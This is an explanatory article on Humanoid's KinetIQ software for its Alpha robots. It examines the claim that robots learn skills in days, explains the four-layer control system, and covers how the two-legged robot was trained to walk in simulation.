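# Humanoid's KinetIQ and the claim that robots can learn new skills in days

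## What Humanoid announced and the background to it

Humanoid is a London robotics company that builds human-shaped robots for factories and warehouses. KinetIQ, the software that runs them, assigns work across a fleet and controls each robot's arms, hands, and legs or wheels. In May 2026, short news items began to circulate with the claim that KinetIQ was an "AI brain" that could teach robots complex physical skills in a few days.

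The earliest dated item is *UK startup builds AI brain that teaches robots complex skills in days*, a three-sentence summary from 7 May on Inshorts, an Indian app that condenses news. Inshorts attributed the speed to learning "through simulation and real-world training, at human speed" and to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It gave no source, particular skill or exact number of days. A later item mentioned Reuters footage from the company's London office, so the original report was probably a Reuters video.

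Humanoid had already presented KinetIQ on 5 February, before the May story, in *Introducing KinetIQ*. The Inshorts item does not include the contrast with "months" that usually goes with the claim. Humanoid had drawn that contrast in December 2025, about walking, and its chief technology officer, Jarad Cannon, drew it again in the summer of 2026, about handling objects. The company itself uses the "AI brain" label, for instance in the list of plans in Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35 billion post-money valuation*.

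### The company and its two robots

Artem Sokolov founded Humanoid in 2024. Its legal name is SKL Robotics Ltd., according to Automated Warehouse's *Humanoid introduces KinetIQ framework to orchestrate robot fleets*. Sokolov came from his family's jewellery business, which had grown to about $1 billion in annual revenue, and initially funded Humanoid himself. He had put in around $30 million by the time of the London office visit described in *Inside Humanoid's plan to put a robot in every home* (Nugent, 2025). At that point, the company had 160 staff, rented space in a WeWork building and spent £1 million to £1.5 million a year on computing. Its teams in Vancouver and Boston built the hardware.

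A year later, Humanoid raised $152 million in a Series A round led by the investment firm Prime Movers Lab, with Bosch lined up as contract manufacturer, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*. The round valued the company at $1.35 billion. Humanoid had still not made a commercial delivery, according to the full headline of Eastern Eye's *A London robotics startup has reached unicorn status*, and it planned to release its next generation of robots, Beta, in the last quarter of 2026. The robots in the May story are from the previous generation, Alpha, and their performance figures come from prototypes in laboratories and short trials.

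Humanoid's two Alpha robots share the model name HMND 01. Alpha Wheeled has a humanlike torso and arms on a four-wheel base, and Humanoid intends it for industrial work such as moving containers, picking groceries at the back of a shop and packing. Alpha Bipedal walks on two legs, and the company treats it as a research platform for service and household robots. Humanoid's chief strategy officer, Alina Kolpakova, told Nugent that the company would not approach that market until about 2030.

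| | Alpha Wheeled | Alpha Bipedal |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 220 cm | 179 cm |
| Weight | 300 kg | 90 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 29 | 29 |
| Payload | 15 kg | 15 kg |
| Top speed | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Running time | 4 hours | 4 hours |

A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving. An elbow that only bends has one, and a wrist that bends and twists has two. The figures for the two-legged robot are from Humanoid's *ALPHA BIPEDAL*. For the wheeled one, payload and running time are from Humanoid's *ALPHA WHEELED*, and the other figures are from 凤凰网科技's *欧洲诞生一家人形机器人独角兽，A轮融资10亿* (2026), a Chinese report on the funding round. Other published figures differ a little. Oitzman's *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha* (2026) lists 1.5 m/s for the two-legged robot, and eight hours for the wheeled one with automatic charging.

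A 300 kg machine on four wheels stays upright easily, so the hard part of its job is using its hands, while a two-legged robot has to be able to balance before it can do anything else.

### The announcements in order

Humanoid's first announcement was about walking. On 2 December 2025, Humanoid (2025) presented Alpha Bipedal and said it had walked stably 48 hours after final assembly, a step that the company said usually takes weeks or months. Two days later, *Meet Alpha* (Farrant, 2025) described the robot in its headline as *learning* to walk in 48 hours. That is a slightly different claim, because engineers can train a walking program in simulation before the physical robot exists.

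The next announcement, on 15 January 2026, concerned the other robot. Humanoid and Siemens said they had completed a proof of concept, a short trial with agreed targets held before any commercial deployment. The robot had to move totes, the reusable plastic containers used in factories and warehouses. According to AgriTechTomorrow's *Humanoid and Siemens Completed a Proof of Concept to Test Humanoid Robots* (2026), Humanoid first built a physical copy of the set-up for its own testing. It then spent two weeks at the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, where one of the targets was 60 tote moves an hour. Siemens (2026) announced the Erlangen test again on 16 April, in time for the Hannover trade fair and with the chipmaker Nvidia as a partner. Both releases describe the same trial, though readers could easily mistake it for two.

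Humanoid introduced KinetIQ between the two Siemens announcements, with a video of robots handling a grocery order. Wheeled robots packed the shopping, and a two-legged robot unpacked it at the customer's home, following a woman's spoken instructions. Gizmodo's *This video of hilariously slow robots putting olive oil in a bag* praised the robots for working out their movements as they went, without remote control or a rehearsed routine, but noted that they were very slow. Euronews (2026) covered the same video and added that the company had earlier got a robot walking within two days of assembly, so the software and the fast walking result were already being reported together three months before May.

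Humanoid published its technical account of fast learning last, on 25 June, seven weeks after the Inshorts item. The long post describes KinetIQ Ascend, a method for improving handling skills by trial and error on real robots. In The Robot Report's coverage (2026), Cannon described robots that had needed "months of manual tuning" and were now "outperforming human demonstrations within days". Of everything the company has published, this comes closest to the May claim.

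The May story therefore drew on three separate pieces of work, and no single robot did all three. A two-legged robot walked soon after assembly, thanks to training in simulation. Robots got better at handling objects within days, through human demonstrations followed by practice. A wheeled robot moved containers in a factory in Erlangen for two weeks. The published targets for the factory test covered how many containers the robot moved, how long it ran and how often it succeeded, but not how long it took to learn the job.

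### How a robot learns a movement

A *policy* is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. A thermostat has a very simple policy, written by a person, that switches the heating on if the room is below 19 degrees. Nobody could write out the rules for picking a crumpled bag from a pile, so engineers use a neural network instead and let training set the many numbers inside it. When a company announces that a robot has learned a skill, it means training has produced a policy that works well enough.

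One way to train a policy is *behavior cloning*, in which a person performs the task many times, often by steering the robot remotely (*teleoperation*), while a computer records the camera images and the person's movements at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until its movements match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The policy also picks up the person's pace and bad habits, and it can fail in situations that never came up in the demonstrations. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* describes imitation as the primary way to teach robots manipulation at present. The company thinks imitation works well for impressive demos but doesn't produce robots that outperform people.

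*Reinforcement learning* doesn't need an example to copy. The robot tries something, receives a numerical reward based on how well it went, and training makes the movements that scored well more likely. People learn to throw paper balls into a bin in a similar way. Nobody has to show them the correct arm angle, because they can see whether the ball went in. A policy trained like this can become better than any teacher, but training takes a great many attempts, and most of the early ones are poor. With a real robot, a poor attempt can mean dropped goods or a broken finger joint.

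That is why so much of this training happens in *simulation*, software that calculates how a body moves under gravity, friction and the force of its own motors. Airlines train pilots in flight simulators for a similar reason, since a crash there does no damage. A computer can also run thousands of simulated robots side by side. University of Leeds' *Meet Clarence, the animal-inspired robot making a world-first leap* describes a legged robot trained entirely on a computer, after which the researchers loaded the finished policy onto the machine.

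A policy trained in simulation can fail on a real robot because the simulator differs from the physical world. These differences are called the *sim-to-real gap*. A person who has only driven in a video game would probably brake too late on their first wet road. Similarly, a robot's motor may respond a few hundredths of a second late, or the floor may have less grip than the simulated one.

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy that lets a robot see its surroundings, understand an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the olive oil in the bag", and act on it (Mescoli, 2026, *How Robots Learn to Understand Humans*). Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and images, so it can recognise olive oil. They then train it further on recordings of the specific task, as Physics World's *How AI is transforming human robots*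 explains. The advantage over older robot programs is that one network can do many tasks when given different instructions, without a new program for each.

The Inshorts phrase "simulation and real-world training" covers more than one of these methods. Humanoid uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train balance and joint control, and with KinetIQ Ascend it uses trial and error on physical robots to train the VLA that handles objects. Inshorts attributed both kinds of training to the VLA. That may be partly right, because Oitzman reported in January that the company also trained some manipulation policies in simulation. But the quick walking in December and the quick improvement in June came from different training on different parts of the software.

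### Why a new task has usually taken months

Computation takes little of the time, and most of the waiting is for people. Oitzman reported that Humanoid had cut post-training, the stage that adapts a general model to a specific job, to several hours.

First, an operator has to record demonstrations. Physics World describes this as time-consuming manual work, because the operator must perform the task deliberately and repeatedly. The recordings also need variety, because a policy trained only on totes that stood square to the shelf may mishandle one that stands at an angle. So engineers train a policy, watch where it fails, record more examples of that situation or adjust the software by hand, and train again. Each round is short, but there can be many.

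The number needed depends on how reliable the robot has to be, and factory work requires high reliability. The Erlangen target of 60 tote moves an hour amounts to 480 moves in an eight-hour shift. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would fail 24 times a shift, so a worker would have to step in about every 20 minutes. At 99.9%, the level Humanoid aims for with KinetIQ Ascend, there would be about one failure every two shifts. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers need to see about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, which would take 50 hours at the Erlangen pace.

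Walking is slow to develop for a different reason. There are no demonstrations to record, but the team spends months closing the sim-to-real gap. It runs the policy on the new robot, finds where the robot differs from its model, corrects one or the other, and tries again. Humanoid modeled the hardware very precisely before building it so that there would be less to correct.

For handling, Cannon described tuning as shrinking from months to days, with practice on the robot replacing the rounds of adjustment that engineers used to do by hand. People still have to provide the demonstrations that the robots outperform, and recording them takes additional time.

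## How the four-layer control system works

Recorded demonstrations and practice on real robots train only one part of KinetIQ, the VLA that moves the hands. Humanoid has built three other layers around it to share out work, plan the steps of a job and keep the robot upright. *KinetIQ*, a technical overview that the company published alongside the February announcement, numbers the layers from System 3 at the top to System 0 at the bottom. The numbering borrows from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman popularized the terms System 1 for fast, automatic thinking and System 2 for slow, deliberate thinking.

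| Layer | Controls | Receives | Passes down | Speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 3 | The fleet | Orders from the site's software | Tasks for individual robots | Seconds to minutes, or longer | Assigns work on outdated information |
| System 2 | One robot | A task, camera images, progress signals | Short instructions | Seconds to minutes | Chooses the wrong step or misses a failure |
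| System 1 | Hands, torso and pelvis | An instruction, camera images, the robot's posture | Target poses | 5 to 10 predictions a second | Misses a grasp, stalls, or reports a success that didn't happen |
| System 0 | Joints and balance | Target poses, joint sensor readings | Joint commands | 50 times a second | Can't reach the pose, or loses balance |

Each layer uses the one beneath it as a set of *tools*. In AI software, a tool is a program that a model can send a request to and get a result from, such as a weather service used by a chatbot. In KinetIQ, a tool can be a physical skill or a whole robot. The layer making the request needs information about what the tool does and whether it worked, but not about how it works inside.

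### The grocery order in the February video

Humanoid illustrated the idea with the grocery video it released with KinetIQ. As Gizmodo described it, a robot in a kitchen takes a spoken order and passes it to wheeled robots elsewhere. The kitchen robot then appears to do nothing for a while, because its only job at that point is to relay the request. The wheeled robots put one packet of cocoa powder and one bottle of oil into a paper bag, and a man next to them takes the bag.

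Gizmodo wrote that packing the two items takes "an eternity" and that the walking robots move as if "recovering from surgery". The job is harder than it looks because the bottle can break and the bag can tear. Gizmodo found the slow video more believable than clips of dancing robots, but still considered the technology unproven.

A video of one successful order can't show how often orders fail or how the software works. But Humanoid's overview gives enough detail to follow the bottle of oil through the four layers, including a grasp that fails.

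### System 3 gives the job to a robot

The order first reaches System 3 as a task request. In a shop or factory, these requests come from software that already runs the site, such as an inventory system. According to The Robot Report's *KinetIQ framework from Humanoid orchestrates robot fleets* (2026), System 3 also receives changes and reassignments from that software, and reports back progress, performance figures, completed jobs and problems. System 3 considers the site's standard operating procedures and arranges for robots to replace each other at a workstation.

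To keep track of all this, System 3 uses workflows that Humanoid compares to *Petri nets*, a way of drawing processes in which many things happen at once. A Petri net has places, which stand for states such as "order waiting" or "robot free", and tokens, which represent the particular orders, robots or objects in those states. A transition moves tokens between places, and can happen only when the right tokens are in position. For the oil, the transition "start picking" needs one token on "order waiting" and another on "robot free". It moves both to "picking", so the robot can't be assigned to another order. If every robot is busy, the order stays in "order waiting".

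System 3 can change Humanoid's workflows while they are running, switching transitions on and off as robots break down, jobs overrun or a manager changes the priorities. It keeps a provisional allocation of work and revises it as conditions change, rather than calculating one best plan for the day. If the robot with the oil order breaks down, another can take over without the rest of the fleet starting again. A site can begin with a few simple tasks and rough rules and add to them later.

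System 3 has information about jobs, locations and results, but not about grasps or arm movements. It depends on the layers below to report results correctly. When a situation is ambiguous, it can request guidance from the site's own systems. Humanoid also wants to develop System 3 to work out better workflows from records of past jobs, which would reduce how much engineers have to specify by hand.

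### System 2 plans the steps

Each robot has its own System 2, which receives the task "put a bottle of oil in the bag" and breaks it into steps. Humanoid uses an "omni-modal" language model, which can process text and other kinds of input, including what the robot observes. The model might plan to drive to the shelf, look for the bottle, pick it up, check that it is in the hand, drive to the packing table and place it in the bag. It revises the plan as it goes. A plan that works can become a saved procedure for other robots in the fleet.

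Driving, looking and picking are all tools, and so are operations such as resetting hardware or working out where the robot is. Each tool has *preconditions*, which must be true before it can start, and expected outcomes. For instance, picking might require the robot to be standing at the shelf. System 2 uses a tool the same way whether it is a trained network or a routine that an engineer wrote by hand, so when Humanoid trains a new skill, System 2 can use it without any change to its own logic.

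System 2 works with *symbolic* facts, such as "the bottle is on the shelf" or "the right hand is empty", and leaves distances and joint angles to the lower layers. This makes its decisions readable, so an engineer can look up which step the robot was attempting when something went wrong. It also makes delays less serious, because the robot can wait a second for a reply over the network when it is planning the next minute. This allows Humanoid to use a large, slow model.

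A robot can't pause like that in the middle of a reach. In February, Humanoid ran System 1 partly on the robots and partly in the cloud, where it was easier to try out new and larger models. By June it ran the handling models on an Nvidia Jetson Thor computer inside each robot. Humanoid said this was because one site could have hundreds of robots, and sending all their camera feeds to a data centre in real time wasn't feasible.

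### System 1 moves the hands

System 1 is the VLA. It receives an instruction such as "pick the oil bottle from the shelf", images from several cameras and the robot's current posture. It outputs a series of *target poses*, each giving the position and orientation that a hand, the torso or the pelvis should reach next, but not how far the elbow should bend.

The model predicts these targets in short sequences called action chunks. In the set-up Humanoid described in June, each chunk contains 60 targets, covering two seconds at 30 targets a second. The robot normally carries out only the first six, which take 200 milliseconds, before it switches to a new chunk. The other 54 are a reserve in case the next prediction arrives late. The model calculates each chunk while the robot is carrying out the previous one, and it accounts for the movements already under way so that the arm doesn't jerk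 when the robot switches chunks.

The robot makes five or more new predictions a second, so it can correct its movement within a fraction of a second if someone nudges the bottle during the reach. It still moves slowly in the video, probably because it learned from demonstrations done at a careful pace. Gizmodo attributed the slowness to the robots improvising their movements, but such frequent predictions leave little time for long pauses to compute.

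System 1 also estimates how many steps remain until the task is successfully finished. Humanoid trains this *time-to-completion* estimate as an additional output of the network. Suppose the estimate starts at 100 steps for picking up the oil bottle. As the hand approaches, it might drop to 60 and then 30, which means the pick is on track. If it stays at 30 while the arm keeps moving, something is wrong. System 2 monitors the skill using this estimate and a status report of success, failure or in progress.

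In its later handover tests, Humanoid stopped any attempt that took longer than 30 seconds. A time limit like this ends hopeless attempts, but it can also end a slow pick that is about to succeed, and a robot that gets stuck after three seconds would waste the other 27. With an accurate estimate of the remaining steps, the system can tell a slow pick from a hopeless one.

Progress predictions can also help the model choose movements. It can produce several possible chunks, estimate how far each would advance the task, and carry out the most promising one, though this takes more computing. *Learning to Fold* describes a VLA from other developers that predicts its own success and progress, and uses those predictions both to detect failures as they happen and to choose among candidate movements. The VLA was part of an entry in the LeHome Challenge 2026 that came first of 62 teams in the simulated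 round and second in the real-world final. The entry combined several techniques, so its placings don't show how much the progress predictions contributed.

### What happens when the grasp fails

Suppose the fingers close on the edge of the bottle and it slips. System 1 responds first, reaching for the bottle again when the next camera images show it still on the shelf. Failed grasps are routine at this level. In a June test in which a robot picked steel rings out of a bin, about a third of grasp attempts still failed after extra training, but Humanoid reported that no operator had to step in, because the policy could recover by itself.

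Suppose the bottle has rolled into a corner where the right hand can't grasp it. System 1 keeps trying, and the estimate of remaining steps stops falling. System 2 receives that signal and can restart the skill, change the instruction or switch to a different approach. For example, it could instruct System 1 to use the left arm, since Humanoid's picking model accepts instructions about which arm to use. It could also move the robot half a metre along the shelf before trying again.

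If none of this works, System 2 requests human help through System 3. The lightest form of help Humanoid lists is a written or spoken hint to System 2, such as "move the cocoa first", after which the robot makes a new plan and continues on its own. If the plan was fine but the hand is the problem, a person can take over the arm by teleoperation or control the joints directly, either remotely or on site. One person giving occasional hints could probably look after more robots than one steering each robot through a difficult grasp. Humanoid records these interventions to train the system to recover without help.

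All of this depends on the software detecting the failure. A stalled estimate is a fairly clear signal, but nothing warns of a *false positive*, in which System 1 reports that it has picked up the bottle when the hand is empty. Humanoid counted two kinds of failure in its handover tests, false positives and attempts that ran out of time. If System 2 accepts a false report, the robot drives to the table and makes the placing motion with an empty hand, and System 3 may mark the order as complete. System 2's plan includes a separate check of the result to catch this.

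Deciding when to call a person is hard for other developers' planners too. Google DeepMind introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its latest robot models in July. Among other things, the benchmark measures whether a planning model can predict that a task is impossible and request human help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

### System 0 controls the joints and balance

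System 0 turns the target poses into motor commands 50 times a second. Below it, a simpler control layer runs 1,000 times a second and makes the joints *compliant*, meaning they give way slightly on contact. If the hand hits the shelf, this layer absorbs the impact long before System 1 produces a new prediction.

For the arms, torso and head, System 0 uses *inverse kinematics*, which calculates the joint angles that will put a hand in a given position. If the upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long, the elbow must bend to about a right angle to put the hand 42 cm from the shoulder. This angle can be calculated from the geometry of a triangle, without training. But the elbow could point up or down, and a robot that can also lean from the waist has many more ways to reach the same point.

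Engineers can therefore set preferences for each task. The controller can move only the arm for precise work, or lean the torso forward to reach a bottle at the back of a deep shelf. The controller can also enforce strict rules. For example, when the robot carries a tote, the controller can lock the two hands at a fixed distance and angle from each other so that they don't crush the tote or pull it apart. Humanoid considers such rules hard to guarantee with a trained policy alone. System 1 can switch the lock on and off as the task requires.

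Humanoid used reinforcement learning in simulation to train the policy that controls the two-legged robot's legs. The policy handles walking, balance and recovery from a push. System 1 gives it a target position and orientation for the pelvis, and can make the robot walk, turn or squat by changing that target, without planning footsteps.

The leg policy treats upper-body movements as an outside disturbance. When the robot reaches for the bottle, the legs respond much as they would if someone had leaned on its shoulder. This lets Humanoid change how the arms work without retraining the legs. The disadvantage is that Alpha Bipedal doesn't use its arms to keep its balance, the way a person slipping on ice would. Humanoid acknowledges this limitation and accepts it in exchange for predictable behaviour and skills that work on both robots.

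Humanoid gave two different accounts of System 0 on the same day. In the announcement, it said that System 0 uses whole-body control trained by reinforcement learning on both the two-legged and the wheeled robot, and The Robot Report repeated this two days later. In the technical overview, inverse kinematics controls the upper body of both robots, and the trained policy is only for two-legged walking. The overview is probably more accurate, since it explains how the parts fit together and why the company chose them. If so, the learning on the wheeled robot takes place in the layers above, and System 0 calculates how to move its arms to their targets.

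### Separate layers or one network

Humanoid's main argument for separate layers is that engineers can test and adjust one without changing the others, and can trace a failed order to the layer responsible. The company believes this brings products to market sooner. Separate layers also let both robots use the same upper-body controller, so a grasping skill from the wheeled robot should work on the two-legged one without System 1 needing any information about the wheels or legs. Humanoid describes the division as a good fit for the current state of AI and expects the layers to become less distinct over time.

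By contrast, *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American robotics company Figure, argues that walking and handling objects can't be separated cleanly, because lifting an object changes the robot's balance and taking a step changes what it can reach. Robots with separate controllers for the two tend to walk, stop, steady themselves and then reach, and Figure considers these transitions slow and fragile. In Helix 02, one network uses data from all the cameras, touch sensors and joints to set targets for every joint, from the legs to the fingers, 200 times a second.

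Figure demonstrated this with a robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The robot completed the task in four minutes, with 61 actions and no human intervention. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. Such movements would be much harder for a robot whose legs respond to the rest of the body's motion as a disturbance.

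Even so, Helix 02 has three layers. A slow System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, System 1 produces the joint targets, and System 0, running 1,000 times a second, handles balance and contact. Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, so it learned to coordinate the arms and legs. Similarly, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 model controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips", while a separate reasoning model plans the steps, tracks progress, corrects failures and coordinates several robots, as Parada describes. All three companies separate planning from movement, but they disagree about whether to divide control of the body at the waist.

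Figure and Humanoid also differ in how the planner communicates with the layer below. Humanoid's System 2 sends an ordinary sentence, which an engineer can read in a log. Figure's sends *latents*, lists of numbers that can carry more detail than a short sentence but can't be read directly. Using latents probably makes Figure's robots behave more smoothly and their failures harder to trace.

Results from Figure's next model don't settle the argument. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese report from September, describes tests of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes where Figure had collected no data and made no adjustments. The robot tidied rooms, made beds and folded towels with a success rate of 56%. In one clip it missed an object, changed its angle and tried again. Figure raised the success rate from 9% by changing only the data used for early training and keeping the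 same architecture, so the improvement isn't evidence for a single network. Speed was a problem here too, as folding four towels took more than five minutes.

No published test has compared the two designs on the same robot and task. Humanoid's choice is probably only a small disadvantage for factory work on wheels, because the wheeled robot hardly needs its arms for balance. It is a bigger disadvantage for the two-legged robot, because every reach disturbs its balance and only the legs can correct it.

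## How the two-legged robot learned to walk in simulation

Alpha Bipedal weighs 90 kg, so a fall can damage it. The leg policy Humanoid trained in simulation therefore has to work reasonably well the first time the robot stands up.

Learning on the real robot would have been slow and destructive. In their survey *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) write that training usually requires tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous operation with people standing by to reset the robot. Newer algorithms need much less. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) got simulated humanoids to walk after the equivalent of 12 to 14 minutes of one robot's experience, but each robot fell about 440 times, or roughly once every two seconds, before it could walk.

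### The training loop

Humanoid has published only an outline of how it trained the robot. It used reinforcement learning in Nvidia's Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, with thousands of scenarios running in parallel. It hasn't disclosed the exact number of scenarios, the reward, the algorithm or the computers it used. The details below describe general practice among other teams that train walking robots in a similar way.

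Isaac Lab is free software for simulating and training robots. According to Nvidia's *Isaac Lab* (2025), it runs both the physics and the training on a graphics processor (GPU), which avoids the slow copying of data to and from the computer's main processor. A single GPU can therefore simulate thousands of copies of a robot. All the copies use the same policy, but one may be turning left while another recovers from a push.

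The policy typically sets a target angle for each joint 50 times a second. It bases these targets on *observations*, a list of numbers that includes the angle and speed of each joint, the direction of gravity, the commanded walking speed and the policy's previous output. A simple controller turns each target into motor force, pulling the joint towards the target like a spring and damping the movement so that the joint doesn't swing past. The simulator then calculates how the body moves. Humanoid includes its own low-level joint controller in the simulation, so the policy learns how the joints respond to its commands.

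After each step, the copy receives a reward. Developers often add up more than 20 separate terms, but Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, needed fewer than ten:

| Reward or penalty | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate | Makes the robot walk where it should |
| Reward for each step without a fall | Keeps it upright |
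| Reward for lifting the swinging foot to a set height | Prevents shuffling |
| Penalty for a tilted torso | Keeps the body steady |
| Penalty for straying far from a default posture | Prevents extreme joint angles |
| Penalty for crossed or badly turned feet | Prevents tripping |
| Penalty for abrupt changes in the commands | Makes the movement smooth |

A common formula for the speed reward is exp(−*e*²/0.25), where *e* is the difference between the commanded and actual speed in metres per second. If the command is 0.5 m/s, a robot walking at that speed scores 1, one walking at 0.3 m/s scores 0.85, and one standing still scores 0.37. Because the score rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the commanded speed, even a clumsy first step forward scores slightly more than standing still.

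In Seo and colleagues' set-up, an attempt ends as soon as any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground. The copy then starts again and loses the reward it could have earned by staying up. Nearly all the copies fall quickly at first, and heavy penalties at that stage would make it harder for them to discover walking. The team therefore increased the penalties gradually as the attempts became longer.

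Training then updates the policy, usually with an algorithm called *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used PPO with 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Each copy took 24 steps, about half a second of walking, before every update. A second network, the *critic*, predicted how much reward would follow from each situation. PPO made movements more likely if they led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if they led to less. It also limits how much one update can change the policy, because a large change based on half a second of walking could undo earlier progress. The team repeated this cycle of walking and updating 1,500 times.

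Training doesn't always produce the walk that engineers want. Some of Rudin and colleagues' policies dragged a leg or held the body too high, so the team had to adjust the weights of the reward terms and train again.

Once the simulated walk is good enough, engineers stop the training and load the policy onto the robot. Many test it in a second simulator first, because a policy that relies on a quirk of one simulator will probably fail in another. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), which describes a humanoid system for industrial safety, reports this step. On the robot, real sensors supply the observations and real motors receive the target angles. Rudin and colleagues found that ANYmal's map of the ground was less accurate than the simulated one, so they limited the real robot to 0.6 m/s.

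### Varying the simulator or measuring the robot

Much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from the motors, which can't always deliver the force the policy specifies, and from small errors in the simulated weight of each part.

*Domain randomization* varies the simulator's physics during training. *SafeGuard ASF* varied the floor's friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25, the robot's body mass by up to 15%, and its motor strength by up to 10%. If the real values are within these ranges, the policy should be able to control the real robot, even though nobody has measured them exactly.

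The disadvantage is that the robot can become too cautious, like a person who takes short, careful steps everywhere because they don't know whether the pavement is dry or icy. *FADA* (2026) describes domain randomization as standard for humanoids but notes that broad ranges often make policies too conservative. Bao and colleagues add that narrow ranges may not cover the real robot, while very wide ones can make the task too hard to learn. They say engineers choose the ranges largely by rule of thumb.

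*System identification* means measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match. Humanoid relies mainly on this approach and cites the method in *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025). Bjelonic and colleagues hang the robot up so that its legs swing freely, move all the joints back and forth at increasing speed for about 20 seconds, and record the joint angles. They then run the same commands on 4,096 simulated copies, each with different guesses for every joint's inertia, damping, friction and angle offset, and for the delay between a command and the movement. A robot with 12 joints has 49 of these values to find, four for each joint plus the delay. A search algorithm keeps the guesses that best reproduce the recording, varies them and tries again. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one GPU.

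Bjelonic and colleagues tested how much this matters by training ANYmal with and without the fitted numbers. Without them, the real robot failed within about three seconds of starting to walk forward, and a crane caught it. With them, it walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s. In both cases, they varied the ground and pushed the simulated robots but didn't randomize the robot's own physics.

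Humanoid says it chose this approach because the policies are less conservative and easier to combine with the layers above. Bjelonic and colleagues have some evidence for the first reason. Their ANYmal walked with straighter knees and used 32% less energy, adjusted for weight and distance, than an earlier ANYmal, although part of the saving may have come from the newer version of the robot. The approach also suits a company that designs its own hardware, since it already has detailed 3D models to start from.

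However, most of that evidence comes from four-legged robots, which are harder to tip over. Measurements also go out of date as joints wear and motors heat up, and they can't cover everything the robot may step on. In *HuMBLE* (2026), policies for the humanoid Atlas R1 worked in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The developers solved this by making the simulated ground rougher. Bao and colleagues recommend careful measurement followed by narrower randomization. Humanoid's description of "deliberately limited" randomization fits that advice.

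### What the 48 hours measured

Humanoid said it ran 52.5 million seconds of simulated walking in two days. That is about 20 months, slightly more than the "nearly 19 months" in its announcement. Fitting it into two days means the simulation ran at about 300 times real time on average. The robot took its first real steps after 3.2 million simulated seconds, or 37 days, which would have taken about three hours to simulate at that rate.

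Two days isn't especially fast for 52.5 million simulated seconds. Rudin and colleagues' 1,500 updates took about 2.9 million simulated seconds, close to the amount Alpha Bipedal needed for its first steps, and one GPU simulated them in under 20 minutes, or around 2,500 times real time. At that rate, Humanoid's training would have taken six hours. A humanoid is more complicated to simulate than ANYmal, and the two days probably also included several training runs or pauses to test the policy on the robot.

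The 48 hours in the announcement run from final assembly to stable walking, but Humanoid's product page describes the robot as walking stably after "48 hours of training". Both could be true if the team trained the policy during the two days after assembly, but the training could also have started earlier. Measuring the joints requires a finished robot, and if Humanoid followed the method it cites, the search for the right numbers would have taken 10 to 24 of the 48 hours.

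Either way, the count leaves out most of the work. Humanoid spent five months going from first design to working prototype, which it compared with an industry average of 18 to 24 months. During development, its engineers compared six leg designs in simulation and used the results to choose motors and distribute the weight. They also built *digital twins*, simulated robots with the same software connections as the real ones, to test the control software before running it on hardware. Before the robot was fully assembled, they had probably already done much of the debugging that usually comes afterward.

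That preparation should also make later policies quicker to produce. In January 2026, Humanoid said it could train a policy from scratch and run it on a real robot within 24 hours. It didn't say which skills this applied to.

Humanoid says Alpha Bipedal can walk in straight lines and curves, turn on the spot, sidestep, squat, hop and run. It didn't say which of these movements the robot could do at the 48-hour mark, how far it had walked or how often it had fallen. The company also reported that the robot could handle pushes of up to 350 newtons, about the weight of a 36 kg object. The effect of a push also depends on how long it lasts. A 350-newton push lasting a tenth of a second would change a 90 kg robot's speed by about 0.4 m/s, while one lasting a full second would change it by nearly 4 m/s. In training, Rudin and colleagues changed ANYmal's speed by up to 1 m/s with each push.

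### How long other teams needed

Before 2021, training a four-legged robot to cross difficult ground typically took 12 to 120 hours. Rudin and colleagues cut this to under 20 minutes, and to under four minutes on flat ground. Fast training came later for humanoids because they fall more easily and have more joints to control.

Seo and colleagues published their 15-minute method in December 2025, the same month as Humanoid's announcement. They used algorithms that learn from each piece of simulated experience many times, whereas PPO discards it after an update. They trained their policies on rough ground with frequent pushes and ran them on two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and Booster T1.

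*XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) reports the fastest result so far. The system trains a *world model*, a network that predicts how the robot's body will respond to a command. The policy can then practise inside this model, which runs much faster than the simulator. Training can also use the model to calculate how to change a movement to increase the reward, instead of working this out from thousands of random variations. The simulated G1 learned to walk on uneven ground in 46 seconds, not counting up to three minutes to start the software.

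| Work | Robot | Hardware | Training time | Walked on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | ANYmal (four legs) | One workstation GPU | Under 20 minutes | Yes |
| Seo and colleagues, 2025 | Unitree G1, Booster T1 | One gaming GPU | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Humanoid, 2025 | Alpha Bipedal | Not disclosed | Two days, with first steps after about three hours | Yes |
| *SafeGuard ASF*, 2026 | Unitree G1 | One gaming GPU | 30–45 minutes | Yes |
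| Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | Unitree G1 | Four data-centre GPUs | 46 seconds | No |

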